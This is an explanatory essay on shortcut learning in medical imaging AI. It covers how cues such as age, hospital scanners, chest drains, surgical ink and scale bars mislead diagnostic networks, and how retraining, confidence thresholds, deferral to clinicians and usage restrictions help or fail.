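Shortcut testing deals with cues such as age, which a doctor might have good reason to consider. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) gave a network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, that draw on the same internal features. By strengthening or reversing the influence of the age output during training, they made those features carry more or less information about age. They trained 125 networks this way and measured how unequally each performed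 for patients of different ages. If the inequality rises and falls with the amount of age information, they conclude that age is acting as a shortcut.

For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between age information and inequality was weak (0.22) in the original data. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers dropped patients from the training data until those with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation disappeared.

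The amount of age information in a network was, on its own, a poor predictor of how much its performance varied with age. Among networks that contained similar amounts, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data.

The method can also show that a suspected cause of unequal performance is probably not responsible. In a collection of skin images, acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, and the model's performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing the amount of age information in the model did not reliably change those differences. Removing that information would probably not have helped, and the developers would have had to look for another cause.

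Shortcut testing works only for attributes that someone has recorded. It also requires retraining the model, which a hospital that buys finished software usually cannot do. Because Brown and colleagues look for unequal performance between groups, they could miss a cue that harms every group equally.

### Using the model only where it was trained

If a model's shortcut fails in other hospitals, the obvious remedy is to use the model only where it was trained. Zech and colleagues' results give this some support, because restricting each of two networks to its own hospital would have avoided a drop in AUC. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, and the NIH network had 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

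Restricting a model to its home hospital would not work for the COVID-19 detectors, because no hospital resembles their training data. If the NIH hospital had used one on its own patients, every image would have looked like the negative training images, and the detector would probably have missed many infections. A home hospital can be a safe setting only if it supplied training images of patients both with and without the disease.

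Even a single hospital may contain several settings. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether portable scans at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could have used the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

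By those figures, ranking patients by department alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of only about 0.51, because the departments' pneumonia rates are fairly close and 93% of the scans came from the wards. Zech and colleagues did not show that their pneumonia networks used the department, and doing so would have helped little at Mount Sinai. It could help much more in a hospital where one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients.

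In such a hospital, the model could fail even if it were never used elsewhere. Suppose the radiology department moves the intensive care scanner to the outpatient clinic. Outpatients' images would then carry the marks that the model associates with intensive care, so their scores would rise. The staff moving the scanner would have no reason to think that its location affects a diagnosis. A monitor for data shift might detect the change, depending on what it compares.

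The shortcut can mislead doctors even while it still predicts pneumonia. A doctor already knows when a patient is in intensive care, where pneumonia is common, and may count that fact twice if the model's score also includes it. Conversely, when an outpatient does have pneumonia, the model may lower the score because of the scanner.

The evidence therefore supports using a model in the hospital where it was trained only if the hospital knows the model's accuracy for each scanner and department, and tests it again whenever equipment or procedures change. None of these studies followed such an arrangement over time, so the proposal is reasonable but unproven.

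### Retraining the model without the shortcut

A developer who can remove a shortcut has little reason to ask a hospital to accept it, but the model may then find another. Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and Frances Koback trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. When the researchers tried to remove the influence of the clinic and the scanner's manufacturer, the networks picked up other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account by the researchers' own institution, describes these attempts as only marginally successful.

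This is close to a worst case because beans presumably leave no mark on a knee, so if one shortcut were removed, a network could only use another. A network trained to detect pneumonia can instead use the marks the disease leaves on the lungs. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's view that better data improved their detectors far more than new network designs did. They want every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative cases.

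A study of 40,561 X-rays of arms and shoulders had more encouraging results than the knee experiment. Physics World reports that networks trained to spot abnormal images focused on the printed labels in 89% of 500 heatmaps. After the researchers covered the labels, the networks focused on bones and other anatomy in 91%. This is progress, but a network can focus on the right place and still measure the wrong thing there, as the glaucoma result showed.

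A patient's sex can't be covered up in an X-ray the way a label can. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares methods for such cases. One of its tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs when sex was linked to the diagnosis in the training data.

The simplest method is to rebalance the data. For example, if 900 men and 100 women have fluid, while 100 men and 900 women do not, the developer can show the network each image from the two smaller groups nine times. Sex then no longer predicts the diagnosis. Other methods change the network itself. One adds a second classifier that predicts the patient's sex from the network's internal features, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. Another splits the features into a part for the disease and a part for sex, and penalises any statistical link between the two.

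These methods improved accuracy when the misleading link in the training data was strong. Combining rebalancing with a change to the network worked best, and took about as much computing time as rebalancing alone. The methods in the benchmark also differed in how cleanly they separated the two kinds of information, but accuracy scores did not show these differences, so a retrained model can score well and still encode the misleading cue.

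Where these methods work, they support the strict view, because they make repair easy enough that an exception is hard to justify. But the developer must know the cue, have a record of it for the training images, and have some images for every combination of cue and diagnosis. The COVID-19 data had no negative images from the positive source, so there were none to repeat. Training the network to ignore the source would not have worked either, because source and diagnosis matched perfectly, and removing information about the source would tend to remove information about the diagnosis.

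Brown and colleagues had mixed results from removing information about race or age. For enlarged hearts, some networks with less information about race were fairer than the original and just as accurate. In the age-skewed data on fluid, removing age information roughly halved the inequality but slightly reduced accuracy.

### Whether a repair holds in another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections still work at a different hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on one large collection of chest X-rays, using ordinary training and five correction methods. For each network, they measured how much more often it missed disease in one group of patients than in another. With ordinary training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40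 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrections closed that gap while keeping the overall AUC about the same.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other sources. The networks that were most accurate on X-rays from their original source were generally the most accurate on the new X-rays too, but fairness carried over less consistently. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, networks that were fairer on the original source tended to be less fair on the new X-rays, and in three more the link was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness on the original source was a reasonable guide to fairness on the new X-rays.

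A model that is fair on its original data can become unfair on new data. In one example, a network with ordinary training classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate in its original data. In a new collection, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. There was no sign in the original data that the change would affect women more.

Correcting the networks also had a drawback at the hospitals that supplied their training data. In recognising healthy X-rays, networks with more equal error rates tended to give probabilities that were less equally reliable across groups. A predicted risk of 10% might then be accurate for one group and too low for another.

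Yang and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot test in every hospital choose networks whose features hold the least demographic information. In new settings, these were often fairer than the networks that had looked fairest on data from the original setting. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' warning about age information, which concerned comparisons between networks trained on different data. The pattern is only a tendency, so a hospital that receives a "corrected" model still needs to measure its errors for each group of its own patients.

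## Collapsed lungs and chest drains: why declining to answer can make things worse

A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains can fail even at the hospital that supplied its training data. It does best on patients whose doctors have already treated the collapsed lung, and it tends to miss untreated patients, who may die of the condition.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a copy of a well-known network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test images. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected its performance on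 treated patients, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. When the network flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there was not.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays. Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled drains until they had 300 X-rays that showed both a collapsed lung and a drain. Networks trained on 24,000 CheXpert images had an AUC of 0.85 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. On the NIH images, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. None of the healthy-lung X-rays in these comparisons showed a drain, so a network that looked only for drains would have scored close to 1 on collapsed lungs with drains and 0.5 on those without. These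 networks scored above 0.5 on collapsed lungs without drains, so they had evidently learned something about lungs as well.

The lower scores alone do not prove that a network uses the drain, because doctors may leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at the smallest quarter of collapses. They tested eight foundation models, which are networks trained on very large collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. With only a simple classifier added, the best two found 97% and 96% of the small collapses in patients with a chest drain. In patients without one, all eight did no better than guessing. Further training raised the best result to 72%.

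Li and colleagues also had models outline the collapsed area. The best model did this poorly, and slightly worse when a tube was present, so the collapses in patients with tubes were not simply easier to see. The tube is therefore the most likely explanation. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports similar behaviour for collapses of every size.

A harsher test compares patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain with patients who have a drain and no collapse. Kina and Petersen (2026) built one from CheXpert in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. In their training data, three quarters of the collapsed lungs had a drain and three quarters of the other images did not. An ordinarily trained network had an AUC of 0.995 when drain and diagnosis agreed, but 0.23 when they disagreed, which means it ranked the wrong patient higher in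 77% of the second set of comparisons. The figures are uncertain because the test had only 100 images. But if a hospital used such a network to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, patients with untreated collapsed lungs would tend to wait behind people who already had a drain.

### What a confidence threshold offers

Selective prediction looks like a natural safeguard for a flawed detector because the hospital only has to set a threshold and find a radiologist to read the X-rays the model declines. It does not have to retrain the model or know which cue the model relies on.

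Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those mistakes are among the 200 X-rays it is least sure about. If it declines those 200, it makes 40 mistakes in 800 answers. The error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but coverage falls from 100% to 80%, and somebody else has to read the other 200 X-rays. Raising the confidence threshold further would take more of the radiologist's time for each mistake avoided, because a larger share of the declined answers would have been right.

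A shortcut can instead make a model confident in its mistakes. Kina and Petersen explain that ordinary training tends to fit a model's probabilities to how common the disease is among images with the cue and, separately, among images without it.

Suppose that 75% of the training images with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without one. The model then starts from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a collapse when it detects a drain, and 3 to 1 against when it does not. Now take two patients with the same small collapse, one with a drain and one still untreated. The collapse is so hard to see that the lung's appearance alone favours a healthy lung by 3 to 1. Combined with the starting odds, this gives a 50% probability of collapse for the patient with a drain. For the untreated patient, the odds are 9 to 1 against a collapse, so the model is 90% confident that there is none.

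A threshold of 80% then does the opposite of what the hospital wants. The model declines to answer about the treated patient, whose doctor already knows about the collapse, and confidently reports that the untreated patient has no collapsed lung.

### Who benefits when models decline

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested how thresholds affect the people or examples that a shortcut misleads. It sorted each of five datasets into groups by the correct answer and by whether the cue was present.

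One dataset was a set of chest X-rays from CheXpert. The task was to find fluid around the lungs, which doctors can also treat with a drain, and the cue was any support device. The researchers chose the training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed patients with fluid and no device, and the model was usually least accurate on these patients.

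As the models declined more often, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The least accurate group often saw little of that improvement:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the cue, this group's accuracy fell steadily. It usually consisted of blond men.
- On the X-rays, on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and on online comments where toxicity was linked to mentions of Christianity, accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
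- On pairs of sentences, where the model judged whether one followed from the other and negative words were the cue, accuracy rose slowly. By the time the model was answering half the questions, it had gone from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group had gone from 77% to 95%.

The X-ray result is less alarming than the celebrity one. Declining to answer did not steadily lower the model's accuracy for untreated patients, but it did not reliably raise it either. Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over the groups without favouring any of them. On the X-rays, the real model was less accurate for its worst group than the hypothetical one at every threshold.

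### How a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results using margins. A margin is the model's confidence with a sign attached, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They measure confidence as

c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Confidence is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is about 88%. With a threshold τ, the model gives a right answer when the margin is above τ and a wrong answer when it is below −τ, and it declines in between. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is therefore

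P(margin > τ) / [P(margin > τ) + P(margin < −τ)].

In an invented example with two groups of patients, the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 1.5 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. Without a threshold, the model is right whenever the margin is above 0, which happens for 93% of the first group and 40% of the second.

The hospital now sets the threshold at 1. In the first group, a margin of 1 is 0.5 standard deviations below the mean and a margin of −1 is 2.5 below, so under a normal distribution 69.15% of margins are above 1 and 0.62% are below −1. In the second group, a margin of 1 is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean and a margin of −1 is 0.75 below, so 10.56% are above 1 and 22.66% are below −1.

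| | Mean margin 1.5 | Mean margin −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 93% | 40% |
| Right answers, as a share of all patients | 69.15% | 10.56% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all patients | 0.62% | 22.66% |
| Declined | 30.23% | 66.78% |
| Accuracy on the cases answered | 69.15 / 69.77 = 99% | 10.56 / 33.22 = 32% |

If 90% of patients are in the first group, accuracy across the whole hospital rises from 88% to 96%. A manager who saw only this overall figure would conclude that the threshold had worked.

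The threshold removes right and wrong answers at different rates. In the first group, it leaves 74% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. In the second, it leaves 26% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a family of margin distributions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model was right at least half the time to begin with, and never raises it if the model was right less than half the time. The margins must be spread symmetrically around their mean, and each equal step down into the lower tail must remove at least as large a fraction of the remaining cases as the step before. Normal distributions meet both conditions.

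This theorem fits the celebrity photographs, where the model was wrong about most of the worst group. It does not cover the X-rays, where the model was right more than half the time even for the worst group, and the margins were lopsided, with a longer tail of confident mistakes. The X-ray margins looked roughly like the case covered by another of the paper's results, in which two groups' margins have the same shape, of a type that includes the normal distribution, but one is shifted lower. In that case, the lower group never does better than it would with the imaginary model that favours no group.

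A model can become less accurate on the cases it answers without doing more harm. In the second invented group, the model gives 599 wrong answers per thousand patients without a threshold and 227 with one, because it passes 668 patients to a doctor. If the doctor reads those X-rays well, the group is better off than it was with a model that always answered. But the doctor may also trust the remaining answers more, having heard that the model answers only when it is confident, and two thirds of those answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues leave the downsides of declining to later work.

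### Making the groups equal first

If unequal accuracy causes the problem, developers can try to remove it before they add a threshold. Ordinary training reduces the average error. Jones and colleagues also trained models with group DRO, which reduces the error of whichever group has the highest error rate at that point in training. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and a higher threshold then generally helped the worst group on all five datasets. Small gaps remained on the X-rays and the bird photographs.

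Like the other ways of retraining a model, group DRO requires a record of which training images contain the cue. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that this information is often incomplete or missing. Even for chest drains, a well-known shortcut, the public labels are incomplete. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) uses a set of labels called NEATX, which marks drains only in images that show a collapsed lung, so the researchers had to train a network to predict which of the other images contained drains.

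Developers can sometimes find the groups without labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. A person looking at the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. The technique found no difference as clear in X-rays of arms and shoulders.

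### Declining because of the drain

A hospital could instead use the drain to decide when the model may answer. Software can detect drains fairly well. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector that found every drain in its NEATX test images and was 97.1% accurate overall. If NEATX covers only collapsed lungs, these results are weak evidence of its accuracy in other patients. Kina and Petersen's drain detector had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), several of whom work for the company that makes the software they tested, report AUCs above 0.99 for a commercial product, but for feeding tubes, breathing tubes and catheters in large veins, not chest drains.

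The harder problem is deciding what to do once the software has found a drain. If the model answers only when there is a drain, it is limited to the patients who need it least. Answering only when there is no drain serves the right patients, but for them Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.77, and only 60% of the model's alarms were correct. A hospital might still find that useful as a second check, provided nobody treats a negative answer as clearing the patient. On the conditional view, this could be an acceptable intended use, but the hospital would have to judge the model by its results on untreated patients rather than by its overall AUC of 0.87.

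Kina and Petersen correct the model's confidence by recalibrating its probabilities separately for images with and without a drain, as if a collapse were equally common in both groups. In the illustration above, both patients would then get a 25% probability of collapse, because the lung itself looks the same in both. The correction does not change the network's internal features, but it requires the hospital to know whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

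In the main test, the correction raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 where drain and diagnosis disagreed, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 where they agreed. That is a good trade for a hospital looking for untreated patients, since the lost accuracy came from recognising treatment. It also suggests that the network had learned real signs of a collapsed lung but that the drain had outweighed them. Recalibration should also make a confidence threshold fairer, but these experiments measured how well the model ranked patients and did not test declining to answer. With one of the foundation models, the correction overshot, lowering the AUC from 0.90 to 0.73 where drain and diagnosis agreed and raising it from 0.64 to 0.89 where they disagreed. A developer would therefore still need to check the result for each group.

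### Learning when to hand over

Learned deferral takes into account how well the doctor would do, which a confidence threshold ignores. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces the method to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, in which either the model or a human expert decides each case. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), the main difference from plain declining is that the designers usually model the expert's performance as well. In one version, the system estimates the model's and the expert's chances of being right, and hands the case to the expert if the expert's chance is sufficiently higher.

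This could help with drains, because past cases might show that radiologists are more accurate than the model on X-rays without a drain. The system could then learn to hand those over even when the model is confident. But it has to learn this from cases where the true diagnosis is known, and untreated collapses are scarce in the data. A system that relies on the model's stated confidence doesn't get this benefit. If the model is 90% sure that an untreated patient has no collapse, and radiologists are right about 85% of such X-rays, the system leaves the case with the model, even if the model is right about only 70% of them.

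*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that a deferral system may fail to hand over cases where the model is unreliable, and notes that its own method does not explicitly protect particular groups. Medical language models show a similar failure. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators identified 38 altered medical questions that a clinician would have declined to answer, and the model declined only 5.

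In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence threshold and two methods that learn from human answers on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems handed about a tenth of all images to a human, those images included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs, compared with the roughly 10% expected from random selection. More than half of the collapsed lungs still stayed with the model. The study also did not separate patients with drains from those without, so the collapses that reached a human may have been mainly treated or mainly untreated.

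### What people do when the model declines

All these methods need somebody to take over, and their designers usually assume that this person will do as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. In an online survey, the clinicians read about real patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

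Each clinician first handled three cases alone. In the next six, half saw all the AI's predictions. The others saw a notice that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so this system was better than a real one could be. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. The table gives the results for those decisions.

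| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions that were mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the model had declined | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatment, but they still missed more of the needed treatments than when they worked alone. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which could have been chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. After the three cases without AI, clinicians who would see notices in place of hidden predictions had to confirm that a notice didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them still took a notice to mean the patient didn't have it, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their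 attention to other diagnoses. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

In this survey, clinicians were more likely to miss disease when the model declined to answer, which is the same mistake a detector makes when it relies on drains. A radiologist who receives an X-ray that the detector has declined might be less likely to find the collapse than if the hospital had never bought the detector, though this extrapolates from a survey with three diagnoses and no real patients. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier wildlife conservation study, with a single answer to show or hide, in which declining reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

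The mix of declined cases may matter as well. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without saying how common each type would be. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They may expect both answers to come up about equally often and doubt themselves after a long run of one. Studies of baggage and cancer screening have instead found that people overlook whatever is rare. Radiologists know that collapsed lungs are uncommon and probably behave more like the screeners, but either effect would undermine a deferral system that assumes the expert's accuracy is fixed.

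Withholding an answer can also improve decisions. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted how defendants would behave while awaiting trial. People first made their own estimate. The system then showed its risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than that estimate, and people did better than when they always saw the score. A hospital could follow the same order by asking the radiologist to read the X-ray before the software gives or withholds its answer.

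In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) prefer showing an uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag to hiding it. Their examples are loans and criminal reoffending, where hiding uncertain predictions can mean that the software helps with decisions about some groups less often than others. They argue that a flag is easier to defend under British equality law, but they do not claim to know whether it leads to better decisions. A flag would do little for the untreated patient in the earlier illustration, because the model was 90% sure her lung was fine and so would not have flagged its prediction.

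## Skin cancer software and ink marks: restricting what the model may see

Surgeons often mark a mole with ink before they cut it out, so photographs of melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, may show ink more often than photographs of harmless moles. Like a chest drain in an X-ray, the ink is there because of a decision a doctor has already made. But a clinic can usually keep ink out of the photograph, while a drain has to stay in place during the X-ray.

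*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how ink affects a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a lighted magnifying lens. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink.

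| Photographs | Melanomas flagged, of 23 (sensitivity) | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 (95.7%) | 17 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 (100%) | 58 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 (100%) | 3 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and heatmaps suggested that the network was responding to the ink. The researchers suspect that ink appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, probably because ink shifted the scores of melanomas and harmless moles together. Traces of the hospital in chest X-rays seem to have had the same effect on the scores of images with and without pneumonia.

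Cropping gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked. Either something else around the moles had also been causing errors, or the network worked better on tighter close-ups.

### Which way the error runs

A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy and some anxious weeks, but a missed melanoma can kill. By that standard the effect of ink looks fairly mild, since it added 41 false alarms and no missed melanomas. But whether a mark causes false alarms or missed melanomas depends on the training images. If stickers had appeared mainly beside harmless moles, a sticker could make the network miss a melanoma.

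A network that treats ink as a sign of melanoma may also give lower scores to melanomas without ink. In the experiment, the network flagged one melanoma only when it had ink beside it, but one case is too little evidence to establish a general pattern. Suppose a network finds 99% of melanomas with ink and 89% of those without, and that 60% of the melanomas in the manufacturer's test have ink. The manufacturer would report a sensitivity of 95%, but a clinic that followed an instruction to avoid ink would get 89%.

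Forbidding ink marks prevents the false alarms they cause, but it also removes any help they gave the model in detecting melanomas. A manufacturer that forbids ink should therefore measure sensitivity on unmarked skin only. In the 2019 experiment, sensitivity on unmarked skin was 95.7%, but there were so few melanomas that the 95% confidence interval ran from 79% to 99.2%.

Scale bars, which some lenses add to the image to show size, can cause more errors than ink. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added six manufacturers' bars to images of 130 moles and ran them through a commercial product, Moleanalyzer-pro. Its specificity was 87.9% without a bar, and four of the bars reduced that to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the software flagged every harmless mole as a melanoma. None of the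 bars significantly changed sensitivity, but the software still missed at least one melanoma in every set of images, so even the worst bar did not make it label every mole a melanoma.

### Telling people to keep the cue out

Both studies recommend avoiding the cue, and manufacturers now give similar instructions. The London company Skin Analytics makes DERM, software that can discharge patients without a doctor looking at the images. Its *Instructions for Use* (2026) warns against felt-tip marker, stickers and rulers in the image because they could affect the assessment. The warning does not show that DERM relies on any of them. SkinVision's *Instructions for Use*, for another skin-checking product, lists marker and tattoos among the foreign matter to avoid. DermaSensor's *Device label*, for a US device whose tip touches the skin, requires staff to clean off any markings first.

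An instruction is easy to give and requires no change to the model, but it depends on the person holding the camera, who may have learned to do the opposite. PCDS's *Photography for the clinician*, a British guide, advises doctors to include the lens's measuring scale and, if the camera will not focus, to put a small ink dot near the mole. NHS Lothian's *Image Capture Guidance* suggests a ruler. The American Academy of Dermatology (AAD) suggests that patients place a coin, pencil eraser or ruler beside the spot. This advice is sensible for an image that a dermatologist will look at.

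Skin Analytics' *How to take good images* suggests pointing to the relevant mole with a pen when photographing the surrounding skin. These wider photographs are meant for dermatologists, but the current version of DERM can also analyse ordinary photographs, so someone has to keep any that show a pen away from the software.

Few figures exist on how often people follow such instructions, and those for DERM do not cover ink. In 2025 clinics sent it images of 117,824 lesions, and its automatic checks stopped 786 of them (0.7%). Those checks screen for blur, poor light and the wrong kind of image, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a mole beside a ruler would presumably pass.

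There is better evidence that people break other rules. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports on the use of DERM at two English hospital trusts. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics. A routine audit found that staff had taken a small number of images with an unapproved lens. DERM also labelled two melanomas beneath the skin as benign, and a later review concluded that those lesions were unsuitable for the service.

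If ink were occasionally left in the images, the network in the 2019 experiment would wrongly flag only slightly more harmless moles. It wrongly flagged 15.9% of harmless moles without ink and 54.2% with it, so if 2% had ink beside them, the overall rate would be 16.7%.

Scale bars are different because a clinic whose lens has a built-in bar breaks the rule with every image. If the bar makes the software flag everything, staff will soon notice. They might not notice if it lowers the scores, because the software would then discharge more patients and the clinic would appear to be running well.

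An instruction therefore seems adequate only if it is rarely broken and the resulting errors are false alarms that a doctor reviews. It is a poor safeguard against a cue that could get a patient with melanoma sent home.

### Enforcing the restriction in software

A check for ink could work like DERM's existing check for blur. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 photographs contain ink, and the check catches 95% of those but also rejects 2% of the clean ones. It therefore rejects 19 photographs with ink and about 20 without. About half of the rejections are mistakes, but each can be fixed by taking another photograph. The same error rate would be a much bigger problem for chest drains, because nobody can remove the drain and repeat the X-ray.

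Such a filter catches only the cues its developers thought of. Two of the six scale bars had no significant effect on specificity, but another reduced it to zero, so a developer could not assume that an unfamiliar bar was harmless.

Cropping removes any cue far enough from the mole, including one that nobody has suspected, but it also removes useful information. According to its instructions, DERM uses context from the entire dermoscopic image, so cropping would remove some of what it was built to use. Dermatologists may use the surrounding skin too. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that tightly framed photographs made it hard to judge sun damage. Cropping also can't remove ink that touches the mole.

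The remaining option is retraining, which the section on chest X-rays covered. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reports finding and reducing such shortcuts in three kinds of network with less labelling by experts. Retraining would make any breach of the instructions matter less. A manufacturer could still keep the instruction and the filter, because retraining might leave some reliance on ink or miss another cue.

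### DERM in practice

In the English hospital service, GPs refer patients with suspicious lesions, and trained staff photograph the lesions. If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can be discharged with advice to watch for changes. A dermatologist reviews everyone else.

DERM's exclusions restrict its inputs much more than the rule about ink does. It must not assess children, open sores, lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, lesions under nails or on palms and soles, or lesions that have already had a biopsy. According to company data considered in the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. Patients with these lesions go to a dermatologist, as do patients whose photographs fail the automatic checks.

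The fallback can therefore catch mistakes in only one direction. If a stray mark raises DERM's score, a dermatologist sees the patient and can correct the mistake, but if it lowers the score, the patient goes home and nobody else looks at the photographs.

The equipment is also restricted, for good reason. In one company study, DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 97.5% with one lens and 93.4% with another on the same model of phone. The limits have since widened, and Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that a version called DERM Zero had been certified for a standard smartphone. When DERM analyses only ordinary photographs, it uses the whole image, and such photographs have more room for a coin or a ruler. The instructions also allow authorised patients to take the photographs.

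DERM has a European certificate as a class III medical device, the highest-risk class. In May 2025 NICE recommended it for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The conditions include regularly monitoring its accuracy and having a health professional review cases in people with black or brown skin, on whom there is little data. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and did not change the recommendations. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician checks DERM's decisions, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the service.

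According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, one use of the second read is to learn how staff apply the exclusions. It can also reveal the software's mistakes. Thomas and colleagues report that second readers overturned between 36% and 49% of the discharges DERM proposed. Of the overturned cases, 12 of 583 were skin cancer with an older version of DERM, and none of 734 were with a newer one. This is decent evidence for using the newer version autonomously, though it covers only two trusts and a few months.

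All 18 NHS trusts in south-east England are adopting DERM from autumn 2026, in addition to the 25 trusts that already used it, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company says DERM has found over 25,000 cancers among more than 250,000 patients.

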